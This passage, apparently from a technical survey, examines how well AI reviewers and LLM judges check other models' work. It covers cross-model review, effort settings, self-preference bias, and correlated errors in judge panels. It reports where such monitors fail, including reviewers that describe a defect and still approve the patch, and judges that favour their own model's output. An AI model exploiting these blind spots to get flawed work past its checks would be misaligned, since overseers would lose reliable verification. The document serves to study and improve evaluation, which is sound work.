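An outside reviewer usually differs from the writer in more than its weights. It also starts a new session, for example, and often sees less of the background. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, distinguishes four kinds of independence (this is Tae-Eun Song, not the Song of *Mind the Gap*):

- **Context:** the reviewer has not seen the conversation that produced the work.
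- **Time:** the reviewer has no memory of an earlier review of the same work.
- **Structure:** the reviewer is not subordinate to the writer.
- **Model:** the reviewer is a different model.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces in Korean: ten code modules, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. It then planted five errors in each, 150 in total. One error made a calendar function count Saturdays as working days, and another credited OpenAI with a protocol that Anthropic created. Song compared ten kinds of review and ran each three times on every piece, for 900 sessions.

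The table gives each reviewer's F1 score, which combines the share of planted errors that the reviewer found with the share of its findings that matched a planted error. A perfect score is 100%.

| Reviewer | Saw only the work | Saw the work and the original request |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 32.1% | 32.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.0% | 26.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27.0% | 24.0% |
| Claude, new session | 28.6% | 23.8% |

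Claude did the other two kinds of review in the conversation that had produced the work, scoring 27.1% on the first review and 21.7% on the second. Only the second score differed significantly from Claude's score in a new session where it saw only the work. The scores are low partly because reporting a real defect counted as wrong unless someone had planted it.

The difference between models was clearer when Song combined two reviews. One review by Claude in a new session and one by GPT-5.4 together found 85 of the 150 errors (56.7%), while two reviews by Claude in new sessions found 64 (42.7%). The gap is statistically significant (p = 0.006 after correction).

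However, GPT-5.4 found 64 errors in a single review, as many as Claude found in two. The mixed pair may therefore have done better because GPT-5.4 is a better reviewer, rather than because the two models differ. To separate these explanations, the mixed pair has to be compared with two reviews by GPT-5.4. Song made this comparison on the 29 pieces that remained after one GPT-5.4 session failed. The mixed pair found 82 of 145 errors and the two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76. The gap of 4.1 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval from −2.1 to 10.3, so the mixed pair may have had no advantage.

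A similarly small difference appears in *HoF-Bench* (2026), which measures how many of 95 known security vulnerabilities models can rediscover. One pass by each of the four leading models would find 68 on average, and four passes by the strongest one found 65.

Claude and GPT-5.4 still missed many of the same errors. In the main comparison, Claude found 56 errors and GPT-5.4 found 64, including 35 that both found. If their detections had been statistically independent, both would have found about 24 of the same errors. The phi coefficient for their misses, calculated from these counts, is 0.31. Adding a review by Gemini 2.5 Pro raised the share of errors found by at least one model only from 56.7% to 58.0%.

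Changing the model did more than changing the context to vary which errors came to light. Of the errors that at least one of two reviews found, both found the following average shares:

| Two reviews | Found by both |
|---|---|
| Claude, two new sessions | 52% |
| Claude, new session and original conversation | 60% |
| Claude in a new session and GPT-5.4 | 46% |
| Claude in a new session and Gemini 2.5 Flash | 37% |

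Some of the lower overlap with Gemini 2.5 Flash could simply reflect how few errors it found.

Outside models were most useful on the tutorials, where all six kinds of outside review scored higher than any of the four kinds of review by Claude. On code, Claude in a new session scored highest, at 40.7%, compared with 37.2% for GPT-5.4 with the request. GPT-5.4 found slightly more of the planted errors but also raised more objections that matched no planted error. Song did not test these differences for significance.

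A different model also has different gaps in its knowledge. Song attributed 187 of the outside reviewers' 1,995 false alarms to the reviewer's own training. In most of these, the reviewer flagged a real feature or tool as nonexistent because its training had not covered it. A reviewer that shares the writer's knowledge would be less likely to make this mistake.

The experiment has a more basic limitation as a test of blind spots, because Claude planted the errors on purpose instead of making them without noticing. Xiang and colleagues avoided this problem by using the writing models' own failures. Song also ran the comparison on public data containing errors that models had made themselves. There, replacing one of two same-model reviews with a review by another model changed the share of errors found by 0.5 points, with an interval from −1.2 to 2.2.

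### The case for a fresh context

Reviewing in a fresh context requires almost nothing extra. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) describes a method in which the developer copies the finished work into a new session without the original instructions and asks about factual accuracy, consistency, fitness for purpose, possible misunderstandings and omissions.

Having a model review its code in a new session, rather than in the conversation where it wrote the code, is likely to help. The original conversation contains the model's earlier decisions and its reasons for them, which may lead it to defend the code. That conversation can also run to 50,000 tokens, while the code itself may need only 5,000. In a new session, the model is also not told who wrote the code.

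The first version of the paper reported that review in a fresh session beat review in the original conversation, but its test used only the first of three runs. In that run, the fresh session scored 37.2% and the original conversation scored 25.7%. In the second run, the original conversation scored higher, 28.6% to 25.0%.

In the third run, Song found that 92% of the error descriptions recorded for reviews in the original conversation appeared word for word in the script that had written the result files. Song could not confirm that a model had produced these descriptions and excluded the run. Excluding it reduced the advantage of a fresh context from 4.1 points to 1.5, which is not statistically significant (p = 0.26).

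The later study uses the same records but leaves out 14 failed sessions with outside reviewers, which Song originally scored as reviews that found nothing. Counting them that way would lower GPT-5.4's score with the request from 32.3% to 30.9%.

A review in a new session did better than a second look in the original conversation (28.6% against 21.7%), and this was the one finding that held up. Even this comparison is confounded by language, because the replies were often in English in the new sessions and in Korean in the original conversations, and the matching program compared the findings with Korean descriptions.

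The results also varied between runs. Claude's new-session reviews found 56, 37 and 29 errors in the three runs, and the headline comparison used the run with 56. Across all combinations of runs, mixed pairs found between 44.7% and 56.7% of the errors, and pairs of Claude reviews found between 30.0% and 42.7%. Kwon (2026), in *We Fixed the Scorer First*, saw similar noise in a smaller test. Two sets of first-round reviews with identical prompts found 15 and 20 of 24 planted defects, a gap that could easily be mistaken for a difference in ability if it appeared between two reviewers.

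### More effort or another reviewer

A developer can also keep the same reviewer and raise its effort setting, which in recent models controls how much the model thinks, writes and uses tools before it answers.

Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) tested this setting in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, using 90 agent-written patches (proposed code changes) for Django, a tool for building websites. All 90 had passed a benchmark's tests, but after running stronger tests and checking the labels, the researchers classified 55 as wrong and 35 as correct. Three related models, Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, reviewed every patch at three levels of effort. Unlike the reviewers in the contest experiment, these models could run code.

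| Reviewer | Effort | Wrong patches accepted (of 55) | Correct patches rejected (of 35) | Cost per review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus | Low | 37 | 2 | $0.044 |
| Opus | Medium | 26 | 2 | $0.095 |
| Opus | High | 25 | 2 | $0.120 |
| Sonnet | Low | 36 | 2 | $0.023 |
| Sonnet | Medium | 33 | 3 | $0.027 |
| Sonnet | High | 27 | 3 | $0.047 |
| Haiku | Low | 43 | 2 | $0.002 |
| Haiku | Medium | 35 | 7 | $0.004 |
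| Haiku | High | 28 | 4 | $0.008 |

More effort helped all three models, but Opus gained almost nothing beyond the medium setting. At high effort, the three models accepted nearly the same number of wrong patches, even though Opus cost about 15 times as much as Haiku.

Opus at medium effort and Haiku at high effort also caught many of the same wrong patches. Of the 55 wrong patches, Opus rejected 29, Haiku rejected 27, and both rejected 22 (a phi coefficient of about 0.57). Rejecting a patch if either reviewer rejected it would have stopped 34.

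The cheaper reviewer, Haiku, may still reject more correct patches. About one in six Django patches that pass the ordinary tests is wrong, so 600 of them would include about 100 wrong patches. At high effort, Haiku would reject about 49 of those and about 57 of the 500 correct patches, so more than half of its rejections would be mistaken. About a third of Opus's rejections would be mistaken. These estimates are rough because they are based on only 35 correct patches, of which Haiku rejected four and Opus rejected two.

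These three reviewers all come from one model family, so the study can't show whether another developer's model would do better. *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research* (2026) compares eight models from five providers as reviewers of the same scientific code. They caught between 31 and 46 of 47 planted defects. They also rejected between 0 and 40 of 69 changes with no planted defect, although most of those objections were about real weaknesses in the code or its tests.

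Results from industry are harder to interpret because several things change at once. The delivery company DoorDash reviews code with two Claude models, one as a scout and the other as the reviewer. On 105 test cases, this pair reported 504 real problems, compared with 164 for GPT-5.5 working alone. A pair from different families, Kimi K2.6 and Claude Fable 5, found the largest share of problems, weighted by severity. But the two pairs differ in strength as well as family, and both differ from GPT-5.5 in the number of passes.

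Reviewers sometimes notice a defect and approve the patch anyway, so not every failed review reflects a blind spot. Shen and colleagues also had language models read the 290 reviews that had accepted a wrong patch. In 111 of them, the reviewer had described the defect that made the patch wrong but still approved it, as Anthropic's evaluator did before its prompt changed. Some of these approvals may have been reasonable, because for 32 of the 55 wrong patches, the original request may not have required the behaviour that the stronger test checked. In such cases, stating the requirements more clearly could help without any change of model.

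Shared training data may explain some of the other misses. Opus could often reproduce the official Django fix, which it had probably seen in training, from the text of the original request alone. At high effort, it accepted 57% of the wrong patches when it could reproduce the whole fix and 31% when it could reproduce only part of it. Shen and colleagues suggest that Opus may have approved patches because they resembled the fix it remembered. Harder problems could also produce this pattern, and they did not run the memory test on the other models. If memory is the cause, a reviewer from another developer could have the same weakness, because Django's code is public and other models have probably trained on it.

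## Judges that favour their own model's work

Developers often use a language model as a judge to assess work that, unlike code, can't be tested by running it, such as a summary, a job application or medical advice. The judge's prompt contains the task, one or more answers and sometimes a list of criteria. The judge then either scores each answer or picks the better of two. Companies also use judges outside pipelines, to compare models.

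Factors unrelated to quality, such as the order of the answers, can affect a judge's choice. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, had models choose between two summaries and then swapped the order. GPT-4 reversed its choice 25% of the time, and Llama 2 89% of the time. Researchers therefore often run each comparison in both orders and average the results.

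Self-preference is a judge's tendency to rate its own model's output higher than its quality warrants. It matters most when the judge compares its own model's work with work from another source. If every draft comes from the judge's own model, adding the same bonus to each score doesn't change their ranking, but it can still lift a weak draft over a fixed threshold.

### A high win rate can be deserved

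In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models answer 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without seeing which model had written them. Claude Opus 5 placed its own answers above 99.4% of their rivals. The other seven judges also ranked those answers highly, above about 86% of their rivals, so the 99.4% figure alone overstates Claude's favouritism.

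A judge can favour its own answers even when it ranks them low. Qwen 3.5 122B placed its own answers above 30% of their rivals, while the other judges placed them above only 20%. The win rates from other judges in the table are calculated from the published ranks.

| Model | Win rate, own judge | Win rate, other judges | Rank gap (places) | Score gap (0–5 scale) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.5% | 48% | 2.94 | +0.32 |
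| GPT-5.6 Terra | 93.7% | 62% | 2.22 | −0.75 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 73.7% | 56% | 1.24 | +0.67 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.4% | 86% | 0.97 | +0.02 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 30.2% | 20% | 0.73 | +0.64 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56.8% | 47% | 0.68 | +0.55 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 59.8% | 50% | 0.65 | −0.09 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 18.8% | 14% | 0.32 | 0.00 |

Ansari and colleagues' main measure is the rank gap, which is the average rank that the other seven judges give a model's answer minus the rank that the model's own judge gives it. The answer is the same in both cases, and only the judge changes. All eight judges favoured their own answers, by an average of 1.22 places out of a possible seven.

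This figure slightly overstates how far a judge lifts its own answer, because moving that answer up moves others down. If all eight judges lifted their own answers equally, a lift of 1.07 places would produce a gap of 1.22. The other judges gave Opus's answers an average rank of about 2.0, so its gap of 0.97 was close to the maximum possible, about 1.0.

The other judges are also language models, and doctors had not finished their own review of the answers, so a judge may sometimes have been right to rank its own answer higher than the others did.

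### Reference panels and strict judges

Another way to control for answer quality is to compare the judge with a reference panel. *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) takes the win rate a model gives its own answers and subtracts the win rate the panel gives them. The result is called the DBG score, for the difference between the biased judge and the "gold" judge.

Qwen2.5-72B, for example, preferred its own answers to Llama-3.1-70B's 52.3% of the time. The panel preferred them 54.5% of the time, so Qwen's score is −2.2 points, which is no sign of self-preference. Llama judged the same contest a tie, but the panel preferred Llama's answers only 45.5% of the time, so Llama's score is +4.5 points.

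The panel of GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 agreed with human annotators on 74 of 100 test pairs. Any preference the panel shares with the judge cancels out in the subtraction and goes undetected.

Chen and colleagues model the score as the average of σ(δ + b) − σ(δ). Here δ is how much better the judge's own answer really is, b is the bonus the judge adds to it, and σ is an S-shaped function that turns a difference in quality into a probability of winning. The same bonus has less effect when one answer is much better than the other. With b = 0.5, the score is 12 points if the two answers are equally good (δ = 0) but less than 2 points if the judge's own answer is far better (δ = 3).

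Bad judgment can also look like self-preference. Suppose a weak model's answers deserve to win 8% of the time, but the model picks winners at random. It picks its own answers 50% of the time, which gives it a DBG score of 42 points even though it doesn't favour itself. Chen and colleagues found a score of 41.7 points for Qwen2.5-0.5B and 2.1 for Qwen2.5-14B, and concluded that larger models are less biased. Some of that difference may arise because the smallest models can't tell good answers from bad. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports on a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues in which more capable judges were no less biased, and sometimes more so.

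*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) separates self-preference from uncertainty by comparing how often a judge picks its own inferior answer with how often it picks an equally poor answer from a similar model. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that this comparison attributed almost 90% of the measured self-preference to judges' uncertainty.

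Some judges are also stricter than others, which can make scores misleading. Suppose model X gives its own answer 6 points and Y's answer 5, while model Y gives X's answer 4 and its own answer 3. Both put X's answer one point ahead, but X gives each answer two points more than Y does. That difference in strictness is enough to explain why X seems to favour itself and Y seems hard on itself. Strictness probably also explains GPT-5.6 Terra's odd results in the medical study, where it gave its own answers lower scores than the other judges did but still ranked them above almost all their rivals.

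Chae and colleagues made this kind of adjustment for ten models. Each model made 30 selections of 20 story ingredients from a list of 200 sentences. All ten then scored all 300 selections from 1 to 7, without being told which model had made them. Kimi K2.6 gave its own selections an average of 4.88 and the others 3.79, but nearly every judge rated Kimi's selections among the best.

After adjusting for each judge's strictness and the quality of each model's selections, Chae and colleagues still found a self-preference of 0.18 points. It came from two judges, Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3, that gave almost everything one of two neighbouring scores. Without them, it was 0.003 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.06. An average near zero doesn't rule out self-preference in individual judges, and the effect varied considerably between judges when they allowed it to differ.

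### Recognition or familiarity

In 2024, Panickssery and colleagues suspected that models show self-preference, favouring their own text, because they recognise it. They had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarise news articles, choose the better of two summaries and, separately, pick out their own. GPT-4 identified its own summaries 73.5% of the time. After training on 500 articles, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 identified theirs more than 90% of the time, and their self-preference rose linearly with recognition. Models trained on unrelated tasks, such as counting vowels, showed the same linear relationship.

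They also labelled the summaries with their sources and then swapped the labels. On one set of articles, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 switched their preference to the summary now labelled as their own, but on the other set their preferences showed no clear change.

Panickssery and colleagues acknowledge that a correlation does not prove that recognition causes the preference. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) suggests that a model may instead write in a certain style because it judges that style to be good, and would then prefer it from any author.

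Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, argue that judges favour their own model's work because they favour text they find predictable. They measured predictability with perplexity, which is low when a text consists of words the model was likely to choose, so a model's own text tends to have low perplexity.

One study used conversations in which people had voted for the better of two answers. Four of the six models it could test favoured low-perplexity answers more strongly than people did, and to a similar degree whether or not the judge had written them. GPT-4 had the strongest self-preference of all the judges compared, but the study could not test whether low perplexity explained this because GPT-4's perplexity values were unavailable.

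One of their examples shows how style can decide a verdict. When a user asked for a list of blue items, GPT-4 began by explaining that it could not see physical objects, while GPT-3.5 just gave a list. The human voter and GPT-3.5 both preferred the plain list, but GPT-4 preferred its own answer.

Chen and colleagues found further evidence that style contributes to self-preference. They had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite the answers of Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.1-70B in the same attractive style. Self-preference, measured by the DBG score, fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points for the smaller model and from 3.3 to 1.4 for the larger one. Some bias remained, so the content of the answers may also contribute.

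The right fix depends on the cause of the bias. If the cause is recognition, a developer may only need to hide who wrote what and use a judge that does not recognise the worker's text. If it is familiarity, a judge will also favour other models that write as it does, and hiding the models' names will not help.

### Hiding and showing the author

Chae and colleagues directly tested how labelling a selection as the judge's own affects its score. They took pairs of story selections that a judge had scored about equally and told the judge that each was either "your own selection" or the work of "another language model". Half of the labels were false. A selection scored 0.43 points higher on the seven-point scale when it was labelled as the judge's own, regardless of which model had chosen it. All ten judges showed this effect.

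In a smaller test with research proposals, the label raised the overall score by 0.2 points on a ten-point scale but lowered the feasibility score. Calling the text "your draft" in a pipeline's judging prompt could therefore shift the score by itself.

Hiding the author avoids that effect, but the judges in the medical study still favoured their own model's answers when they saw no names. Ansari and colleagues repeated the ranking for 200 of the questions with every answer labelled by model, and the average gap fell slightly, from 1.24 places to 1.15. Removing the list of criteria also made little difference, with a gap of 1.26 places on 100 questions.

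These results are compatible because medical answers contain wording that is familiar to the judge, whereas story selections consist of sentences that the models did not write. Chae and colleagues treat their blind result as evidence against the familiarity explanation, since a judge's own choices should also be familiar to it. But a model's habits in what it selects are probably a much weaker cue than its habits of phrasing.

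The labels also differed. "Your own selection" explicitly marks the work as the judge's own, while a model's name does this only if the judge recognises the name as its own. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* found that a model's preference followed the identity researchers had assigned to it, even when that identity was false.

The medical study included two models from each of four families. On average, judges ranked their own family's two answers 1.27 places higher than judges from other families did. Ansari and colleagues point out that this average combines a judge's preference for its own answer with its preference for the answer from the other model in its family.

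The two published averages together give an estimate of each part. Let d be how many places higher a judge ranks its own answer than judges from other families do, and let s likewise be how many places higher it ranks its sibling's answer. The family average is then (d + s)/2 = 1.27. The single-model average is d − s/7 = 1.22, because one of the seven other judges is the sibling. Solving these gives d ≈ 1.39 and s ≈ 1.16. On this estimate, replacing a model with its sibling as judge would remove only about a sixth of the bias, which again points to familiarity.

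### Job applications and office work

Self-preference could affect people wherever one side uses a language model to write and the other uses one to judge. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, took 2,245 résumés that people had written before language models were common writing tools. Several models wrote a new opening summary for each résumé, and each model then chose between its own version and the original. After adjustment for length, wording and other measurable features, the bias of the larger models ranged from 67% to 82%. At 82%, GPT-4o would pick its own summary 91% of the time and an equally good human one 9% of the time.

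The researchers then simulated hiring in 24 occupations. In each run, a model shortlisted four of ten résumés, five written by people and five that were the model's own versions of them. Depending on the occupation, the model's versions were 23% to 60% more likely to make the shortlist than the originals. The gap was largest in business fields such as sales and accounting. These figures come from a simulation, and real employers may combine a model's ranking with other information.

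Much of this may be a preference for machine-written text in general. GPT-4o chose DeepSeek-V3's summaries over its own more often than the reverse. When Xu and colleagues used human judgments of quality as the standard, none of the three models they tested showed a statistically significant preference for its own writing over another model's. An applicant might therefore gain from using any capable model, even if the employer uses a different one.

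Telling the judge to ignore who wrote the summaries lowered GPT-4o's bias from 82% to 61% and Llama 3.3's from 79% to 30%. Taking a majority vote with two very small models lowered GPT-4o's bias to 30%. But replacing the small models with two coin tosses would have halved GPT-4o's bias to 41%, because the coins would outvote it a quarter of the time. Adding random votes makes a judge less biased without making it better at choosing candidates.

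More recent models have shown a similar preference in office work. The research group Epoch AI gave six of them tasks from its staff's work and graded the results by the standard it expects of employees. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met the standard and that the models preferred their own output to better human work.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an earlier test in which Claude Fable 5.1 crammed a chart with information, while Epoch's designer made a clean, simple one. A model that does not treat clutter as a fault when drawing a chart may also fail to penalise it when comparing two charts.

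### Checking the judge against people

Some practitioners think this bias is a poor reason to avoid using the same model as both worker and judge. *Can I use the same model for both the main task* (2025), on the engineer Hamel Husain's website, says that doing so is usually fine because the judge has a different task from the worker. It recommends judges that answer one narrow yes-or-no question, such as whether a reply gave the customer the right refund policy.

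The developer has people label a set of examples, then measures the share of good examples that the judge passes and the share of bad ones that it fails. The examples must not have been used to refine the judge's prompt. If both rates are high, the judge agrees with people, which is what matters. If they stay low, the developer should consider another model. Otherwise, the work of adding a new provider may be unnecessary.

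This test detects leniency whatever the cause. If a worker invents quotations and a judge on the same model overlooks them, the judge will pass examples that people have marked as bad. Asking the judge a narrow question also leaves less room for a preference about style. It may not remove self-preference altogether, since Ansari and colleagues cite a study by Pombal and colleagues in which it persisted even with objective yes-or-no criteria.

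Like a verifier's accuracy, a judge's overall agreement with people can hide a problem that appears when votes for and against the judge's own answers are counted separately. In Wataoka and colleagues' data, people had voted on 2,238 pairs that included an answer by GPT-4, and GPT-4 agreed with 88% of the votes. But people had preferred GPT-4's answer in almost 88% of those pairs, so a judge that always chose GPT-4's answer would have agreed nearly as often. GPT-4 agreed with 94.5% of the votes for its own answers and only 42.5% of the votes against them.

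Wataoka and colleagues use this gap of 52 points as their measure of bias, but mistaken votes can also produce a gap. Suppose GPT-4's answer is really better in 95% of pairs and people vote the wrong way 10% of the time. A perfect judge would agree with 99% of the votes for GPT-4 but only 32% of the votes against it, because most of the votes against it would be mistakes. If a judge from another model family also sided with GPT-4 against the voters on the same pairs, self-preference would be a less likely explanation.

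Even two separate rates can mislead if the examples come from the wrong models. Suppose 80 of 100 bad examples come from other models and 20 from the judge's own model, and the judge rejects 90% of the first group and 50% of the second. It rejects 82% overall, but in a pipeline where its own model writes every draft, it would reject only half of the bad ones. The developer therefore needs labelled examples from the worker that the judge will assess.

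A good worker model produces few bad examples, which makes it hard to estimate how often the judge catches them. If a judge correctly fails 18 of 20 bad examples, its true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 70% to 97%. The labels also cover only the faults that people noticed and the questions that the developer thought to ask. A judge can agree with people every time on whether a reply states the refund policy and still pass one that gives dangerous advice in the next sentence.

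## A panel of nine judges from seven model families

A developer who distrusts a single judge can have several models judge the same work and accept the majority verdict. This protects against mistakes that only a minority of them make. To find out how much protection models from different companies provide, Kohli combined nine judges: two from OpenAI, two from Meta, and one each from Anthropic, Google, Alibaba, Mistral and DeepSeek.

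On the main dataset, MNLI, the judges read two sentences and decided whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. A hundred people had labelled each item, and Kohli counted a judge as wrong when it disagreed with the most common human label. SNLI uses the same task with different sentences, and in AlphaNLI the judge picks the more plausible of two explanations. Kohli took 1,000 items from each of these three datasets, and people had disagreed sharply about a third of them. The fourth test, RewardBench, is closest to a judge's usual work, which is picking the better of two AI responses.

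| Dataset | Average φ | Effective votes | Best judge | Panel | Simulated independent panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 0.391 | 2.18 | 71.8% | 72.0% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 0.354 | 2.35 | 84.2% | 77.7% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 0.328 | 2.48 | 91.2% | 88.7% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 0.440 | 1.99 | 95.5% | 92.7% | 99.5% |

The nine judges were equivalent to about two independent judges on every dataset, according to the effective-votes formula. On MNLI, groups of five judges averaged 1.96 effective votes, and adding the other four raised this by only 0.22.

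The last column comes from a simulation. For each judge, Kohli recorded how often it gave each answer when a particular answer was right, separately for items with low, medium and high human disagreement. The simulation then drew nine independent votes per item at these rates, 10,000 times. The simulated judges therefore made the same kinds of mistakes as the real ones, and as often, but not on the same items. Their majority was right on about 94% of MNLI items, so the real panel scored 22.0 points lower (95% confidence interval 19.5 to 24.1).

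A score of 94% is plausible for nine independent judges that are each wrong about a third of the time. Nine independent voters who are each right on 68% of yes-or-no questions would reach the right majority 87% of the time, and a third possible answer raises that rate because wrong votes can split.

### Unanimous verdicts

All nine judges gave the same answer on 319 MNLI items, and they were right on 290 of those, or 90.9%. They were therefore wrong on about one unanimous verdict in eleven, whereas nine independent judges would have been wrong on about one in 5,000. Unanimous verdicts were still more reliable than split ones, on which the majority was right only 63.1% of the time.

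High agreement among models can hide weaker agreement with humans if nobody has compared their verdicts with human ones. In *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026), three models read 100 excerpts from school maths tutoring and diagnosed where the student had gone wrong. Their agreement, measured by kappa (0 for chance, 1 for perfect agreement), was 0.76 to 0.78 with one another but only 0.52 to 0.60 with the human consensus. A developer who saw only the agreement among the models would probably have trusted their diagnoses.

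Agreement among repeated answers from one model is also an unreliable sign of correctness. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 answers to science and maths questions and found rank correlations of only 0.20 to 0.59 between a model's agreement with itself and the correctness of its majority answer. Agreement was least useful for the most consistent frontier model, which was overconfident but no more accurate.

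### How much ambiguous items explain

Some of the panel's errors are debatable. If 45 people call a pair of sentences neutral and 40 call it a contradiction, nine judges that answer "contradiction" are all marked wrong. All nine judges were wrong on 51 MNLI items, and 36 of those were in the third of items on which people disagreed most. On average, 35% of people had given the panel's answer on those 51 items.

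But ambiguity accounts for only a small part of the correlation. When Kohli shuffled each judge's errors among items with similar levels of human disagreement, the average φ fell from 0.391 to 0.060. On the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were still worth only 2.67 independent votes.

Kohli also estimated the effective votes of people, using ten labels per item, and got 5.79 on MNLI, 4.78 on SNLI and 4.03 on AlphaNLI. Solving the formula for φ gives 0.08 for the human labels on MNLI, 0.12 on SNLI and 0.16 on AlphaNLI, compared with 0.33 to 0.39 for the models. Each human label is a random draw from the hundred that people gave the item, rather than the answer of one of ten fixed people. The draws for one item are therefore independent, and only differences between items can correlate them. This makes the estimate a useful gauge of ambiguity, but it overstates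 the effective votes of a real human panel, because people share habits that drawing from the pool hides.

So the models often failed together on items that people found clear. Kohli attributes only 6.8% of the shortfall on MNLI to shared difficulty, but that estimate uses human disagreement as the measure of difficulty. An item can be easy for people and hard for every model, and Eckhardt and Lee's argument shows that such items would make models' errors correlate even if the models had nothing else in common. But at least part of the overlap looks like a shared bias. On 26 of the 51 items that every judge got wrong, the judges chose "contradiction", which is the right label for only 16.5% of items.

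Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, repeated the exercise with 32 models. By Kohli's method, the 32 were worth 1.97 to 2.23 votes, no more than the nine. Li and colleagues then compared the panel's mix of votes with the mix of human labels, rather than treating one label as right. A random sample of people also only approximates the mix of labels from all hundred, and larger samples come closer. The 32 judges matched the human mix about as well as a sample of 2.3 people on MNLI, 3.8 on SNLI and 3.4 on AlphaNLI. The panel therefore does better when legitimate disagreement is allowed for, but not by much. Adding more judges of the same kind would hardly help, since the 32 had already reached at least 94% of the estimated limit.

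### Other ways to count the votes

Kohli tried to improve the panel by combining the same nine verdicts differently. One method, Dawid–Skene, estimates each judge's typical mistakes from the pattern of agreement, without knowing the right answers. Another gives more weight to judges that were accurate on labelled items. At best, these two methods closed 11% of the gap between the real and the simulated panel. A third method, which gives less weight to judges with correlated errors, closed 21% of the gap on RewardBench but made the panel worse on AlphaNLI.

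Kohli's conclusion that no weighting can overcome the correlation goes a little too far. Giving all the weight to the best judge is also a weighting, and by the figures in the table it closes 33% of the gap on AlphaNLI, 41% on RewardBench and 46% on SNLI, though almost none on MNLI. The developer needs labelled items to find that judge, but Kohli's accuracy weights also required them.

Changing the members can also help. Removing any one of six judges raised the panel's accuracy on MNLI, with the largest gain, 1.3 points, from removing Gemini 2.5 Pro. Li and colleagues started with the five or seven most accurate of their models and replaced at most two, swapping models ranked between first and sixth in accuracy for models ranked between 15th and 32nd. Accuracy rose by 0.1 to 1.1 points. The strongest models' departures from the human labels had overlapped, and the panel's departures became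 more varied after the replacements.

If the judges all lean the same way, the developer can instead change how many objections are needed for a rejection. AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias*, a project at the National University of Singapore, had 14 models judge feedback on 366 faulty student programs. The judges recognised more than 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback. The project used these judgements to estimate how often each feedback-writing model was right. Majority voting reduced the largest error in these estimates only from 17.6% to 14.8%, while treating feedback as invalid whenever at least four judges objected reduced it to 2.8%.

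To see why the rule matters so much, suppose each judge objects to 25% of the invalid feedback and 4% of the valid feedback, independently of the others. Requiring objections from at least eight of 14 judges would then flag only 1% of the invalid feedback. Requiring at least four would flag 48% of it, and just 0.2% of the valid feedback. Real judges tend to object to the same feedback, so the difference would be smaller. Even if the panel accurately estimates how much feedback is invalid, it may have picked out the wrong pieces, because false alarms and misses can cancel out.

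### Which models make the same mistakes

Nine judges are too few to show why two models make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used the published answers of 71 models on Helm, a Stanford leaderboard, and 349 models on a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. For each pair of models, they took the multiple-choice questions both got wrong and counted how often the two picked the same wrong option.

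When both models in a pair answered a Helm question incorrectly, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with one third if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Some of this agreement would occur among any test-takers, because question writers try to make wrong options tempting.

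Kim and colleagues then estimated how much each shared feature adds to this agreement when the others stay fixed:

| Feature of the pair | Helm | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Same developer | +2 points | +7 points |
| Same base architecture | not available | +8 points |
| Both one standard deviation more accurate than average | +14 points | +5 points |

The last row adds up three of the published coefficients. Accuracy matters far more than the developer on Helm, and somewhat less on Hugging Face, where many models are variants of a few open ones. A company's name is not a reliable guide to shared errors in either case. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the Helm questions that both got wrong, although neither company had announced a connection between the models.

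The same doubt about families arises when researchers measure φ. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 15 models from nine families (this is Josef Chen, not the Chen of *Beyond the Surface*):

| Source and task | Same family | Different families |
|---|---|---|
| Kohli, MNLI | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| Chen, mostly easy questions | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Chen, MMLU-Pro | 0.40 | 0.38 |
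| *SynthAVE*, product labelling | 0.53 | 0.34 |

The gap is large only in *SynthAVE*, where a "family" can include one model with several prompts. In Kohli's panel, each of the three most correlated pairs combined judges from different companies, and the highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Keeping only the most accurate judge from each family left seven judges worth 1.93 votes, less than the original nine were worth.

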